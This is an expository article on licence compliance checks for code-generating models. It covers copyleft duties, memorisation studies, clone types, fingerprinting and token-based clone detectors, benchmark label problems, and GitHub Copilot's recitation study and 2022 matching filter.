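# Licence compliance checks for code models that reproduce training data

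## Copyleft licences, reproduced code and the four types of code clone

Code models are language models that write programs. They are trained on very large amounts of source code, much of it from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Most of that public code is open source, which means that anyone may use it under the conditions in its licence. Occasionally a model's output repeats the text or logic of code from the training data. If the original code came with conditions, a developer who ships the copy in a product may have obligations to the original's author, usually without knowing it. Licence compliance checks are tools meant to catch this. Some compare new code with a stored collection of public code, and others search a project for licence texts and notices.

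### What the licences require

*The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2023) describes two broad families of open-source licences. Permissive licences let people use, modify and distribute the code for any purpose without having to share their own work. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes the software, or a derivative of it, to share the result under the same licence.

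Permissive licences still carry duties. According to the Open Source Initiative's copy, *The MIT License*, the licence's one condition is that the copyright notice and the permission notice appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Apache 2.0 requires a little more. According to *Apache License 2.0* from SPDX, a standard for recording licence data, a distributor must pass on a copy of the licence, mark the files it has changed, and keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. A team that knows where its code came from can meet these terms with little work.

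The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known copyleft licence. Anyone who releases a modified version of a GPL program must release the whole program under the GPL and make the source code available to its users, as the Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about the GNU Licenses* explains. People who receive only the compiled program are entitled to the complete corresponding source, or at least to a written offer of it. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance 2d ed* calls this the most important part of compliance. A company that sells closed software containing GPL code therefore cannot comply just by adding a notice. It must release the program under the GPL, remove the code, or obtain different terms from the copyright holder.

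These duties begin with release, so a company may modify a GPL program and run it internally indefinitely without publishing anything. The Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind the licence, also holds that translating a program into another programming language counts as modifying it, so the translation stays under the GPL. A court could read the licence more narrowly.

A developer normally learns a file's licence terms from a few lines at the top. The Free Software Foundation recommends putting such a notice in every source file, because code without one risks "getting disconnected from its license" when someone copies the file into another program, where it seems to carry a different licence or none. The notice protects whole files, but a single function copied from a file leaves it behind, and a coding assistant typically suggests about that much code. Al-Kaswan and Izadi recount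 that developers got GitHub's assistant, Copilot, to output verbatim copies of copyrighted code with no attribution or licence terms, and that in another case it supplied the wrong author and the wrong licence. A false notice is arguably worse than a missing one, since a user who sees it has less reason to look further.

### How a model comes to reproduce code

A code model writes one token (a word, a symbol or a piece of either) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one of the more likely ones, appends it and repeats. Training makes the continuations found in the training data more probable. If that data contains essentially one way to continue from a given context, the most probable continuation may be the original code, which the model would reproduce token by token without looking it up in a stored file.

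*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines memorisation formally. A model *f* has memorised a string *s* if *s* appears both in its training data *D* and in the output *f(p)* for some prompt *p*. The definition requires only that such a prompt exist, so failing to extract a fragment does not show that the model has not memorised it.

Code that is repeated in the training data is more likely to be reproduced. Yang and colleagues studied CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters. It is tiny and old by the standards of 2026, but anyone can search its training data. They counted how often each memorised fragment occurred in the training data and in the output, and found a rank correlation of 0.804 between the two counts (1 would mean identical rankings). The dataset's builders had already deleted exact duplicate files, so the remaining repeats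 were fragments shared by files that otherwise differed. The correlation does not prove that repetition causes reproduction, but it is in the direction one would expect from the training method.

A prompt that resembles the original context also affects what a model reproduces. The same researchers ran CodeParrot without a prompt, and then with the opening lines of functions from files outside its training set. They sampled 381 memorised fragments from each run and sorted them by content. The number containing program logic rose from 239 without a prompt to 304 with the function openings, and the number with exception handling rose from 9 to 32. A developer who types the first line of a function and waits for the assistant to finish it is prompting the model in much the same way, which suggests that ordinary use draws out more working code, and relatively less boilerplate, than unprompted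 sampling.

### One function in four variants

Researchers who study duplicated code call two similar fragments clones and sort them into four types. The invented function below thins out a list of timestamps, keeping an event only if enough time has passed since the last one it kept. Given the times 0, 10, 35, 50 and 70 and a minimum gap of 30, it returns 0, 35 and 70. Suppose the function sits deep inside a file whose header places the file under the GPL.

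```python
def thin_events(times, gap=30):
    # keep an event only if `gap` seconds have passed
    kept = []
    last = None
    for t in sorted(times):
        if last is None or t - last >= gap:
            kept.append(t)
            last = t
    return kept
```

A **Type 1** clone differs only in layout and comments. Here the comment has gone and two blank lines have come in:

```python
def thin_events(times, gap=30):
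    kept = []
    last = None

    for t in sorted(times):
        if last is None or t - last >= gap:
            kept.append(t)
            last = t

    return kept
```

A **Type 2** clone may also differ in names and literal values. The structure stays the same, line for line:

```python
def space_readings(stamps, delay=60):
    result = []
    prev = None
    for s in sorted(stamps):
        if prev is None or s - prev >= delay:
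            result.append(s)
            prev = s
    return result
```

A **Type 3** clone has added, deleted or changed statements as well:

```python
def space_readings(stamps, delay=60):
    if delay <= 0:
        raise ValueError("delay must be positive")
    result = []
    prev = None
    for s in sorted(stamps):
        if prev is None or s - prev >= delay:
            result.append(s)
            prev = s
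    print(len(result), "readings kept")
    return result
```

A **Type 4** clone does the same job with different syntax. This one jumps straight to the next event that is late enough, using a binary search from Python's standard library:

```python
from bisect import bisect_left

def spaced(ts, minimum=30):
    ts = sorted(ts)
    out, i = [], 0
    while i < len(ts):
        out.append(ts[i])
        i = bisect_left(ts, ts[i] + minimum, i + 1)
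    return out
```

For whole-number timestamps, `spaced` and `thin_events` always return the same list but share almost no lines. The Type 3 variant looks like the original, but with a gap of zero it stops with an error, while the original returns every event. As *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026) points out, Type 3 clones need not do the same job, although code that looks alike often behaves alike.

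The scheme originally described code that human programmers copy and paste, and it applies fairly well to models. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) treats Type 1 output as verbatim recitation and Type 2 output as adaptation, in which the model repeats training code but renames variables and functions to suit the user's project. If a user asks for help with sensor readings, for example, the model might well rename `thin_events` to `space_readings`.

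The four types are less distinct than the listings suggest. Yang and colleagues define Type 1 more strictly, requiring comments and spacing to match, and they acknowledge that their count therefore leaves out slightly modified copies. There is also no sharp rule for when a heavily edited Type 3 clone becomes Type 4. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark category that merges the two for pairs with less than 50% textual similarity. For licence checks, a coarser division is often more useful: verbatim for Type 1, near-verbatim for Type 2 and lightly edited Type 3, and restructured for heavily edited Type 3 and Type 4.

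Restructured code is the main difficulty for licence checks. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) claims that when model output duplicates existing code, it often has the same meaning but different syntax, and that traditional clone detectors struggle with such pairs. This claim is the paper's motivation for building a new detector, not a measurement of how often models produce such code.

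### Three questions for a check

A licence check has to determine whether the code matches existing code, which licence governs the source, and whether the match creates a duty. A tool can get one of these right and another wrong, and a claim that a product "detects licence problems" may refer to any of them.

Two pieces of code can match without either having been copied. The statement `a = 1`, for example, occurs in countless programs, so Yang and colleagues ignored matches shorter than six lines. They also decided against the loose text matching that earlier researchers had used on prose, because programmers working in the same language tend to use the same constructions, and loose matching would report those as memorised. A longer match is stronger evidence of copying, but not proof. Many programmers asked to thin a list of timestamps would write a loop quite close to the one in `thin_events`,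 and a loop written without the original at hand is an independent implementation.

Arbitrary details, such as an odd name, the wording of a comment or a default value of 30, are evidence of copying. A Type 2 clone has lost most of these details. A Type 4 clone may have lost all of them, in which case nothing in its text distinguishes it from an independent implementation. A better matcher is therefore not enough to detect restructured copies, because a tool that recognised every Type 4 clone would also flag every independent solution to the same problem.

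Repetition also complicates these checks, because a model is most likely to reproduce the fragments that occur most often in its training data, and these include commonplace code. For two models whose training data they could not practically search, Yang and colleagues searched GitHub for the output instead and treated a match as a sign of potential memorisation. Any check that searches public code without access to the model's training data can likewise show only potential memorisation.

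**Finding the licence.** Suppose a tool matches a suggestion to `thin_events` and finds the function in five repositories, two under the GPL, two under MIT and one with no licence. This is plausible, since *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 80 papers on licence management, cites an estimate that about 70% of the code on GitHub consists of clones from existing repositories. The MIT copies may be legitimate, because a copyright holder can release the same code under several licences. But somebody may instead have pasted GPL code into an MIT project, even though the GPL gives no permission to relicense it. The tool needs to find the original, and its first match may be a copy. Even the original's licence may be hard to classify. According to Li and colleagues, 31% of the codebases that the auditing firm Black Duck examined in 2022 and 2023 did not contain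 standard licences.

A true match with a known GPL source creates no duty to publish while the program stays inside the company. Not every copied fragment triggers a licence's conditions, either. The MIT condition applies to "substantial portions", which the licence does not define by number of lines. The Free Software Foundation accepts that fair use, meaning use that needs no permission, also applies to GPL code, and notes that its extent varies by country. The tests courts use to decide whether a copy is close enough to infringe are not similarity scores, so a tool can at most sort cases for a person to judge.

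Li and colleagues examined 12 commercial tools and found that they follow roughly the same three steps. The tools search a project for components and snippets that may come from third parties, query a database to confirm the source and attach a licence, and then assess the risk.

### Recall and false positives

Two figures describe how well a check answers the matching question. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real copies that the check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-copies that it flags. Take 1,000 functions written by a model, 50 of which really are copies of licensed code:

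| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real copies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not copies | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. About two in three of the 59 warnings are genuine.

That last proportion depends heavily on how common copies are. If only 5 of the 1,000 functions were copies, the same check would flag 4 of them along with about 20 functions that aren't copies. Five in six warnings would then be false, and developers would soon learn to ignore them.

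A single recall figure can also hide a complete failure on one kind of copy. Suppose 40 of the 50 copies were verbatim or near-verbatim and 10 were restructured. A check that caught all of the 40 and none of the 10 would still have 80% recall. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know which clone types the test contained and how the testers knew which functions were copies.

### Where a check can sit

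The earliest place to check for reproduced code is inside the assistant. A matching filter compares suggestions with an index of public code and withholds any that match. Code referencing instead shows the user the matching suggestion, along with where the code appears and under which licence. Both check the model's output before anyone has renamed a variable, but they cover only that assistant and miss code that a developer pastes in from elsewhere.

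A check in the repository covers code from every origin. Licence scanners look for licence texts, notices and declared dependencies, so they can't detect a lone function copied without its header. Snippet scanners compare fragments of the project with an index of open-source code and can find undeclared copies.

The last place to check for reproduced code is an audit before release, when the GPL's duties are about to take effect and removing a function takes the most work. By then developers may have edited the code for months, turning a Type 1 clone into a Type 3, and the project may have no record of which lines came from a model.

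## Clone detection before code models (to 2020)

Matching filters, snippet scanners and pre-release audits all compare new code with a stored collection far too large to search line by line. The methods for this are older than code models. Researchers developed them to catch plagiarised homework and to find duplicated code in large programs, where a bug fixed in one place remains in the copies. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) found at least 184 tools and techniques in work published up to 2017. One of the simplest ideas, looking for long identical runs of code, matters most for today's checks.

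### Winnowing

Exact copies of whole files are easy to find by comparing the files' checksums. Changing one character changes the checksum, so this method can't find a function that someone has pasted into a longer file. In *Winnowing* (2003), Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken solved this problem by fingerprinting short, overlapping pieces of text. Their algorithm is part of MOSS, a service Aiken has run since 1997 that teachers use to check programming assignments for plagiarism.

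The algorithm first deletes whatever should not count, such as spaces and punctuation, and then takes every sequence of k consecutive characters, called a k-gram, from the remaining text. With k = 3, the code `kept.append` becomes "keptappend" and gives eight k-grams: kep, ept, pta, tap, app, ppe, pen and end.

Next, the algorithm turns each k-gram into a number, its hash, which a computer can look up quickly. A simple method treats letters as digits, with a as 1, b as 2 and so on up to 26, and adds 100 times the first letter, 10 times the second and the third. For "kep" (11, 5, 16) the result is 1,166. The next hash can be calculated from this one. Subtracting the first letter's share of 1,100, multiplying the remaining 66 by 10 and adding 20 for the new letter t gives 680, the hash of "ept". This shortcut hardly matters for three letters, but with k = 50 Schleimer and colleagues found that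 fingerprinting was more than four times slower without it. To keep the numbers small, this example uses the remainder after dividing by 97, so 1,166 becomes 2 and 680 becomes 1. The eight hashes are then 2, 1, 55, 86, 82, 19, 15 and 62.

A text has nearly one hash for every character, so an index that stored them all would be much larger than the text. The algorithm has to discard most of them but keep the same ones in the original and the copy. Keeping every fourth hash doesn't work, because a single character inserted at the start of a file shifts all the positions. An earlier method kept only the hashes divisible by some number p. That method tolerates insertions, but it can leave long stretches of text without a fingerprint. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages with p = 50, the longest stretch was almost 30,000 characters, and the method would have missed any copy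 within it.

Winnowing slides a window along the hashes, w at a time, and keeps the smallest in each window (the rightmost one if there is a tie). With w = 4, "keptappend" has five windows:

| Window | Smallest hash |
| --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 55, 86 | 1 |
| 1, 55, 86, 82 | 1 |
| 55, 86, 82, 19 | 19 |
| 86, 82, 19, 15 | 15 |
| 82, 19, 15, 62 | 15 |

The fingerprints are therefore 1, 19 and 15. The fragment `list.append` from another program has the hashes 48, 43, 64, 86, 82, 19, 15 and 62, and the same procedure keeps 43, 19 and 15. Both fragments keep 19 and 15, the hashes of "ppe" and "pen", so winnowing reports a match.

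The algorithm was certain to find this match because the two strings share the seven-character run "tappend". Any shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters (here six) contains w consecutive k-grams, enough to fill a whole window in each text. Windows with the same contents have the same minimum hash, so the algorithm keeps that hash in both texts, wherever the run appears. It may also find a shorter shared run, but never one shorter than k characters.

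Winnowing provides this guarantee while keeping only a small share of the hashes. Two neighbouring windows together span w + 1 hashes, and moving from the first to the second adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of those hashes is at one of the two ends. If the hashes behave like random numbers, the chance of this is 2/(w + 1). With k = 50 and w = 100, winnowing finds every shared run of at least 149 characters, and on the web pages it kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, just under 2%. Schleimer and colleagues also proved that no method that chooses fingerprints from the window's contents alone can keep a smaller share than 1.5/(w + 1).

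The match on `append` is worthless because nobody copied anything. A larger k suppresses such coincidences but also misses short copies. From informal trials with MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues report that each kind of document has a sharp threshold. At one value of k the matches are mostly real copying, and at a slightly smaller value many obviously are not. They had run no formal experiments on this. They also write that nobody ever reported a false positive, by which they mean two different k-grams with the same hash. A common idiom that two programmers typed separately would not count as one.

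In a separate step, MOSS fingerprints the material that the instructor handed out and discards any match with it, because every student is allowed to use that text. A check on a code model's output needs something similar for boilerplate.

### Tokens in place of characters

Renaming a variable changes the characters wherever the name occurs, which is often enough to defeat a comparison of raw text. Most detectors therefore normalise the code first. Svajlenko and Roy describe the usual procedure. Splitting the code into tokens drops the comments and layout, which takes care of Type 1 clones. For Type 2, the detector also replaces every name with one common marker and every literal value with another. In the time-thinning function from the previous section, this line

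```python
if last is None or t - last >= gap:
```

becomes `if ID is None or ID - ID >= ID:`, which is 11 tokens. The corresponding line in the renamed copy, `if prev is None or s - prev >= delay:`, becomes the same 11 tokens, and the renaming no longer has any effect.

Replacing every name with the same marker discards information about which name stood where. Early versions of MOSS accepted a match only if a consistent renaming turned one fragment into the other. Schleimer and colleagues found that using a single marker for all names and raising k by one worked just as well. Svajlenko and Roy warn that two fragments with quite different names can become identical after normalisation even though they do different things.

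JPlag, another plagiarism detector, compares programs in pairs. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. JPlag converts each program into a stream of syntactic tokens, covers the two streams with common runs of at least a minimum length (12 tokens by default for Python), and reports the share of tokens covered. If programs of 100 and 150 tokens have two runs in common, one of 40 tokens and one of 20, the runs cover 60% of the first program and 40% of the second, for an average of 50%. A third common run of 11 tokens would not change the score. The position of a run in the file makes no difference, so moving a function hardly lowers the score.

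Comparing every pair of programs is practical for a class of students, but not for checking one suggestion against most of the world's public code. Fingerprints work better at that scale because looking up a hash takes about as long in a huge index as in a small one.

### What edits do to a run

Suppose somebody edits a copied function, changing each token independently with probability p. A given run of k tokens then stays unchanged with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, that probability is about 54% for a run of 12 tokens and 21% for a run of 30.

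However, a function contains many overlapping runs, and a match requires only one of them to be unchanged. The last two columns below give the chance that a 60-token function still contains at least one unchanged run of the required length, under the same assumption.

| Tokens changed (p) | A given run of 12 survives | A given run of 30 survives | Some run of 12 survives in 60 tokens | Some run of 30 survives in 60 tokens |
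| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 54% | 21% | 99.8% | 54% |
| 10% | 28% | 4% | 95% | 17% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.1% | 58% | 0.9% |

A minimum of 12 tokens tolerates many more edits than a minimum of 30, but it also allows more coincidental matches. Even `spaced`, the Type 4 version of the time-thinning function, shares a run of exactly 12 normalised tokens with the original: the opening line, with its two parameters and one default value, and the start of the first assignment. Many unrelated Python functions begin the same way. (JPlag uses its own, coarser tokens, so its count would differ.) A minimum of 30 excludes this match, but it also misses most copies in which a tenth of the tokens have changed.

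The independence assumption is the weak part of this calculation because real edits come in clumps. The Type 3 version of the function has a new check at the top and a new `print` near the end, and 35 consecutive normalised tokens between them match the original. Clumped edits like these leave longer unchanged runs than the formula predicts, while evenly spread edits leave shorter ones. For example, changing every twelfth token of 60 alters only five tokens, about 8%, but leaves no unchanged run of 12. A person who adapts a pasted function probably edits in clumps, but a model that rephrases code while writing it can change something on every line. That is closer to the even spread and makes the copy much harder for the matcher to detect.

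The p in the formula covers only the changes that remain after normalisation, so it does not include new names, new literal values, comments or layout. This helps a great deal, because a single renaming changes many tokens (the name `last` occurs four times in the short example). Adding or deleting a statement still breaks a run, as does swapping two statements, replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop or turning a comparison around.

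### Ignoring the order of tokens

One way to tolerate such edits is to ignore the order of tokens. *SourcererCC* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015) treats each function as a bag of tokens, which are its keywords, names and literal values. Two functions match if the tokens they share amount to at least a set proportion of the longer one, normally 70%. Swapping two statements doesn't change the number of shared tokens, and exchanging `for` for `while` lowers it by only one or two.

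To avoid comparing every pair of functions, SourcererCC sorts the tokens in every bag in the same order, with the rarest first. If two bags of five tokens must have at least four in common, each can contain only one token that the other lacks, so the first two tokens of each bag must include at least one shared token. The tool therefore needs to index only part of each function, about 30% when the threshold is 70%, according to the companion paper *SourcererCC and SourcererCC-I* (2016). On an ordinary workstation with 12 GB of memory, SourcererCC searched 250 million lines of Java in four and a half days. Of the 4.7 million functions longer than ten lines, 51% had at least one clone, which gives an idea of how often a check would find several possible sources for the same code.

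However, SourcererCC keeps names as they are, so it handles thorough renaming poorly. `thin_events` and its Type 2 copy `space_readings` each have 28 tokens as SourcererCC counts them, but they share only 11 (39%). At a 70% threshold the tool would miss the pair, while a detector that normalises names would find the two functions identical.

### Trees and graphs

Other detectors compare the structure of the code. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which each statement or expression is a node with its parts as branches. A tree-based detector such as Deckard looks for similar subtrees. A graph-based detector builds a program dependence graph, which links two statements if one uses a value that the other computes or if one decides whether the other runs. Swapping two unrelated statements changes the text and the tree but not this graph. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic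 Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) says that the first paper on semantic clones, from 2008, defined them by matching subgraphs of this kind.

These methods need a lot of time and memory. In the timings that Sajnani and colleagues report for a million lines of code, Deckard took 72 minutes and SourcererCC took 90 seconds, and Deckard ran out of memory on larger inputs. Identical token runs have the same hash, so one lookup finds every copy. Trees that are similar but not identical have different hashes, and no fast general method is known for finding a common subgraph in two arbitrary graphs. Without an index, a detector has to compare pairs. The 4.7 million functions in the Java collection make about 11 trillion pairs, and a billion files would make 500 quadrillion. Trees and graphs also require code that parses, but a coding assistant's suggestion often starts or stops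 in the middle of a statement.

No program can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. This follows from Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation. Any detector of Type 4 clones therefore has to approximate, however much computing power is available.

### Recall by clone type

Measuring recall requires knowing where the clones are, and for a long time few authors of detectors could say. Sajnani and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first makes artificial clones. It takes a real function, applies one small edit of a kind that developers typically make to pasted code, and inserts the result into another program. For Java they generated 37,500 such clones, and the five tools they tested found these percentages:

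| Tool | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SourcererCC | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NiCad | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| iClones | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| CCFinderX | 99 | 70 | 0 |
| Deckard | 39 | 39 | 37 |

CCFinderX matches token sequences and isn't designed to detect Type 3 clones. iClones also matches sequences but can merge neighbouring matches across a gap. NiCad normalises names and then accepts pairs that are at least 70% similar. Each clone in the test contained a single edit in a function of at least 15 lines, so the perfect scores show that a tool can cope with each kind of edit separately, but are little evidence of how it would handle a copy with twenty edits.

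The second benchmark, BigCloneBench, consists of real code. It draws on the same 250 million lines of Java, from 25,000 open-source projects, and covers 43 common tasks such as copying a file or sorting an array. Keyword searches found about 78,000 candidate methods (Java's term for functions), and human judges decided whether each one performed the task in question. Any two methods judged to perform the same task count as a clone pair. The benchmark has about 8.9 million pairs, of which almost 4.8 million are for copying a file.

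Software sorted the pairs by type. It divided the pairs that were not Type 1 or 2 by textual similarity: "very strongly Type 3" for 90% or more, "strongly Type 3" from 70%, "moderately Type 3" from 50%, and "weakly Type 3 or Type 4" below 50%. This last category holds 95% of the pairs. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, since nobody had checked them against human judgement.

On BigCloneBench, SourcererCC found all the Type 1 clones and nearly all the Type 2 clones. It found 93% of the very strong Type 3 pairs, and 99% when both copies were in the same project. For strong Type 3 pairs, recall fell to 61%. NiCad had the best recall overall. *SourcererCC and SourcererCC-I* summarises the tool's Type 3 recall as 86–99%, well above 61%, which illustrates how much recall depends on which Type 3 clones a test includes. The same paper puts precision, the share of reported clones that are real,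 at 86%. Svajlenko and Roy helped to create BigCloneBench and also co-wrote the SourcererCC paper, so these are not independent measurements, although other researchers can rerun the benchmark.

The older tools worked well on verbatim and near-verbatim copies, but they began to have trouble when 10–30% of a function had changed. A detector with a 70% similarity threshold should, by design, find little below that level. Svajlenko and Roy acknowledge that very few tools aimed to detect clones with different syntax, and that those tools "are not very proficient".

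### Doubts about the labels

BigCloneBench became the standard dataset for newer clone detectors, neural networks that learn from labelled pairs and try to recognise Type 4 clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul argue that its weakest category cannot support this use. The judges looked at methods one at a time, and nobody checked the resulting pairs. The judges' instructions also allowed a method to do other things besides the named task. A method that uploads a file to a server counts as copying a file, so it forms a "clone pair" with every other method that copies a file, even if their main purposes differ.

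To find out how much this matters, the two researchers drew 406 pairs from the weakest category and checked whether the two methods in each pair had the same main purpose. They agreed that 27 pairs did. After weighting the sample to represent the whole category, they estimated that 93.9% of its pairs are mislabelled. Some of the methods did not perform the named task. For example, of two methods that the benchmark lists under "transpose a matrix", one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

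The figure depends on how a clone is defined. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul counted a pair as clones only if both pieces of code had the same main purpose. A definition that accepted any shared task would reject far fewer pairs. They also rated the pairs themselves and at first disagreed on 42, most of which they later agreed were mislabelled. Even if all 42 count as genuine clones, the estimate falls only to 84.4%, so the conclusion seems fairly safe.

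The criticism does not affect the recall figures for Types 1 and 2, whose pairs really are near-identical text. The researchers did not assess the labels for the stronger Type 3 bands. The criticism applies to studies of semantic clones, and the researchers estimate that 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed contain results that the bad labels could affect. Many of those papers report an F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, above 90%. But a program that answers "clone" every time has an F1 of 98% on the full benchmark, because about 97% of the labelled pairs are positive.

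### Learned detectors on new code

Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, looked at a different weakness. Researchers usually split the pairs at random, so a network trained on some file-copying methods is then tested on others. In practice, a detector will mostly be used on code for tasks outside the few dozen in its training data. They therefore tested three well-known models with published F1 scores between 94% and 98% (CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid) on tasks absent from the models' training data.

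The mildest version of the test trained each model on all but one of 23 tasks from BigCloneBench and tested it on the remaining one. Average F1 fell to 86% for CodeBERT, 77% for ASTNN and 67% for CodeGrid. A harder version trained the models on BigCloneBench and tested them on SemanticCloneBench, which pairs different answers to the same Stack Overflow question. Half of the 2,000 test pairs were clones, and the models were right 50%, 49% and 51% of the time, no better than random guessing. Their F1 scores were 64–66%, while a program that flags every pair as a clone would get 67%.

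The two criticisms are hard to separate. Kitsios and colleagues trained on BigCloneBench's labels, so bad examples, rather than the new tasks, may have caused some of the collapse. The training method also matters. When they retrained the models to place clones close together and non-clones far apart, CodeBERT's accuracy on SemanticCloneBench rose to 85%, while ASTNN reached 62% and CodeGrid stayed at 51%. General-purpose language models given only one clone pair and one non-clone pair as examples lost much less on new tasks, about three points on average, but their scores were low to begin with. The best of them, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 of 68%. All of these models are much weaker than those of 2026.

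Newer models appear to perform much better on cleaner data than on BigCloneBench. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested seven publicly available embedding models, which turn a piece of code into a list of numbers so that similar pieces get similar lists. They measured the chance that a random clone pair scores higher than a random non-clone pair, which would be 50% for guessing. The first model they tried scored 75% on BigCloneBench and at least 99% on six other datasets, and the remaining models showed the same contrast. The researchers could not rule out that some of the test code was in the models' training data.

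One of the six datasets behind the near-perfect scores, POJ, consists of solutions that different people wrote to 104 programming exercises, and any two correct solutions to the same exercise count as clones. Most of its clone pairs are therefore independent implementations, which a licence check should not flag.

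## Copilot's first filter for matching public code (2021–2022)

Learned clone detectors were still research tools when code models reached ordinary developers. GitHub's check for its assistant, Copilot, used the older method of searching for long runs of matching text. GitHub released Copilot as a technical preview in late June 2021. According to Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the Unfulfilled Promises of an Artificial Intelligence Future* (2021), Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model derived from the language model GPT-3, and responses ranged from glee to predictions that companies would soon fire their programmers.

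GitHub said that Copilot rarely copied code, and it had a study to support this. Bjarnason (2021), in *Research recitation*, a note dated 30 June, called the study "hugely biased" and accused GitHub of handwaving. Others accepted the result without question. *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?*, on the law blog TechnoLlama, repeated the headline figure that Copilot copied 0.1% of the time, which sounded negligible.

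### The recitation study

*Research recitation*, a study by Albert Ziegler at GitHub, examined how often Copilot quoted its training data to users. GitHub (2021) republished the study on its blog that August. Nearly 300 employees had used an early version of Copilot in their daily work, and Ziegler took the Python suggestions they had received up to 7 May 2021. There were 453,780 of these over 396 user-weeks. A user-week is a calendar week in which one person actively used Copilot on Python code.

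A program made the first selection. It split the code into "words", counting brackets and punctuation marks as words and ignoring whitespace. It kept a suggestion if at least 60 words in a row also occurred in the training data. An average non-empty line has about ten words, so the minimum was roughly six lines, the same length that Yang and colleagues later chose. Code the user had already typed counted towards the 60, because Copilot might have helped write that too. Without its comment, the `thin_events` function from the first section has fewer than 50 words, so the program would have ignored a standalone copy of it.

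This left 473 suggestions, about 0.1% of the total, which Ziegler sorted by hand. Many were repeats, since Copilot often makes nearly the same suggestion again after the user types another line. Removing them left 185. He set aside another 144 because they were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or code with more or less one obvious way to write it. He counted only the remaining 41 as recitations, because they overlapped with the training data in a specific piece of code or comment. That is one for every ten user-weeks (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks), or about one in 11,000 suggestions.

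Copilot mostly recited code that many people had copied before. Each of the 41 recitations occurred in at least ten files of the training data, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred. Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GNU General Public License, which appeared in the training data more than 700,000 times. Recitations also clustered near the beginning of files, where the model had little context. One recitation was almost entirely coursework for a robotics class that people had uploaded in several variations. GitHub later changed Copilot so that it made no suggestions until a file had a minimum amount of content.

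The rate depends on which matches are counted. Including all 185 distinct matches would raise it from one every ten user-weeks to one every two. Ziegler acknowledged that others might sort the cases differently and published the matching fragments so that they could. He also warned that the users were GitHub and Microsoft developers, whose habits might not be typical. Students and people who write many short scripts spend more of their time in nearly empty files, so they would probably see more recitations.

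The study measured false alarms but not missed copies. If the selection program had run for everyone in the trial, each user would have received slightly more than one warning a week, and about 17% of the warnings would have concerned a recitation. Ziegler examined only the suggestions that the program had selected, so nobody knows how many of the other 453,307 were copies with enough edits to break up the 60-word run. He also noted that the tool had difficulty detecting some cases with an obvious source.

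He concluded that Copilot should tell users when a suggestion overlapped with the training data and where the text came from. The preview had no such feature in the summer of 2021, although GitHub planned to add one.

### The Quake routine

Within days of the launch, Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, posted a recording of Copilot reproducing a function from a video game. SD Times (2021) identifies it as the fast inverse square root from Quake, a short routine famous among programmers for an obscure arithmetic trick. The source code of the game, Quake III Arena, is under the GPL, as DeVault (2021) notes in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?* Copilot also added a licence notice. According to DeVault's *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, it gave the wrong licence, with much weaker obligations than the GPL's, and named an author who had not written the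 code.

Copilot had no filter that users could switch on at the time, so the case isn't evidence of how well one works. It also isn't evidence of how often copying happens. DeVault, whose company competes with GitHub, says the prompt was deliberately suggestive.

The routine fits Ziegler's description of code "that everybody quotes", but wide copying doesn't cancel a licence, so a famous function can still be under the GPL. GitHub also hadn't kept copyleft code out of the training data. SD Times reports that when the programmer Leonora Tindall asked whether her GPL code was in it, GitHub's support staff replied that "All public GitHub code was used in training."

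### The filter of June 2022

GitHub introduced its filter in June 2022. GitHub (2023) dates the launch of Copilot for Individuals to the same month. According to *Preview*, a GitHub blog post from later that year, the filter lets developers block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. Users chose during set-up whether to turn it on.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a fuller description from GitHub's FAQ. Copilot compared each suggestion and the code around it with public code on GitHub, looking for matches of about 150 characters. If it found one, it did not show the suggestion. A GitHub guide lists this as one of five tests, alongside those for toxic language, relevance, code quality and unique identifiers. Copilot cuts short or discards a response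 that fails any of them.

The filter's 150-character minimum is close to Ziegler's minimum of 60 words. Without its comment, `thin_events` has 121 characters, not counting whitespace. That is about 2.6 characters per word as Ziegler counts them, so 60 words would be about 155 characters. A strict 150-character rule would let this function through if Copilot reproduced it without the comment and nothing around it matched. With the comment, the function has 161 characters and the rule would block it.

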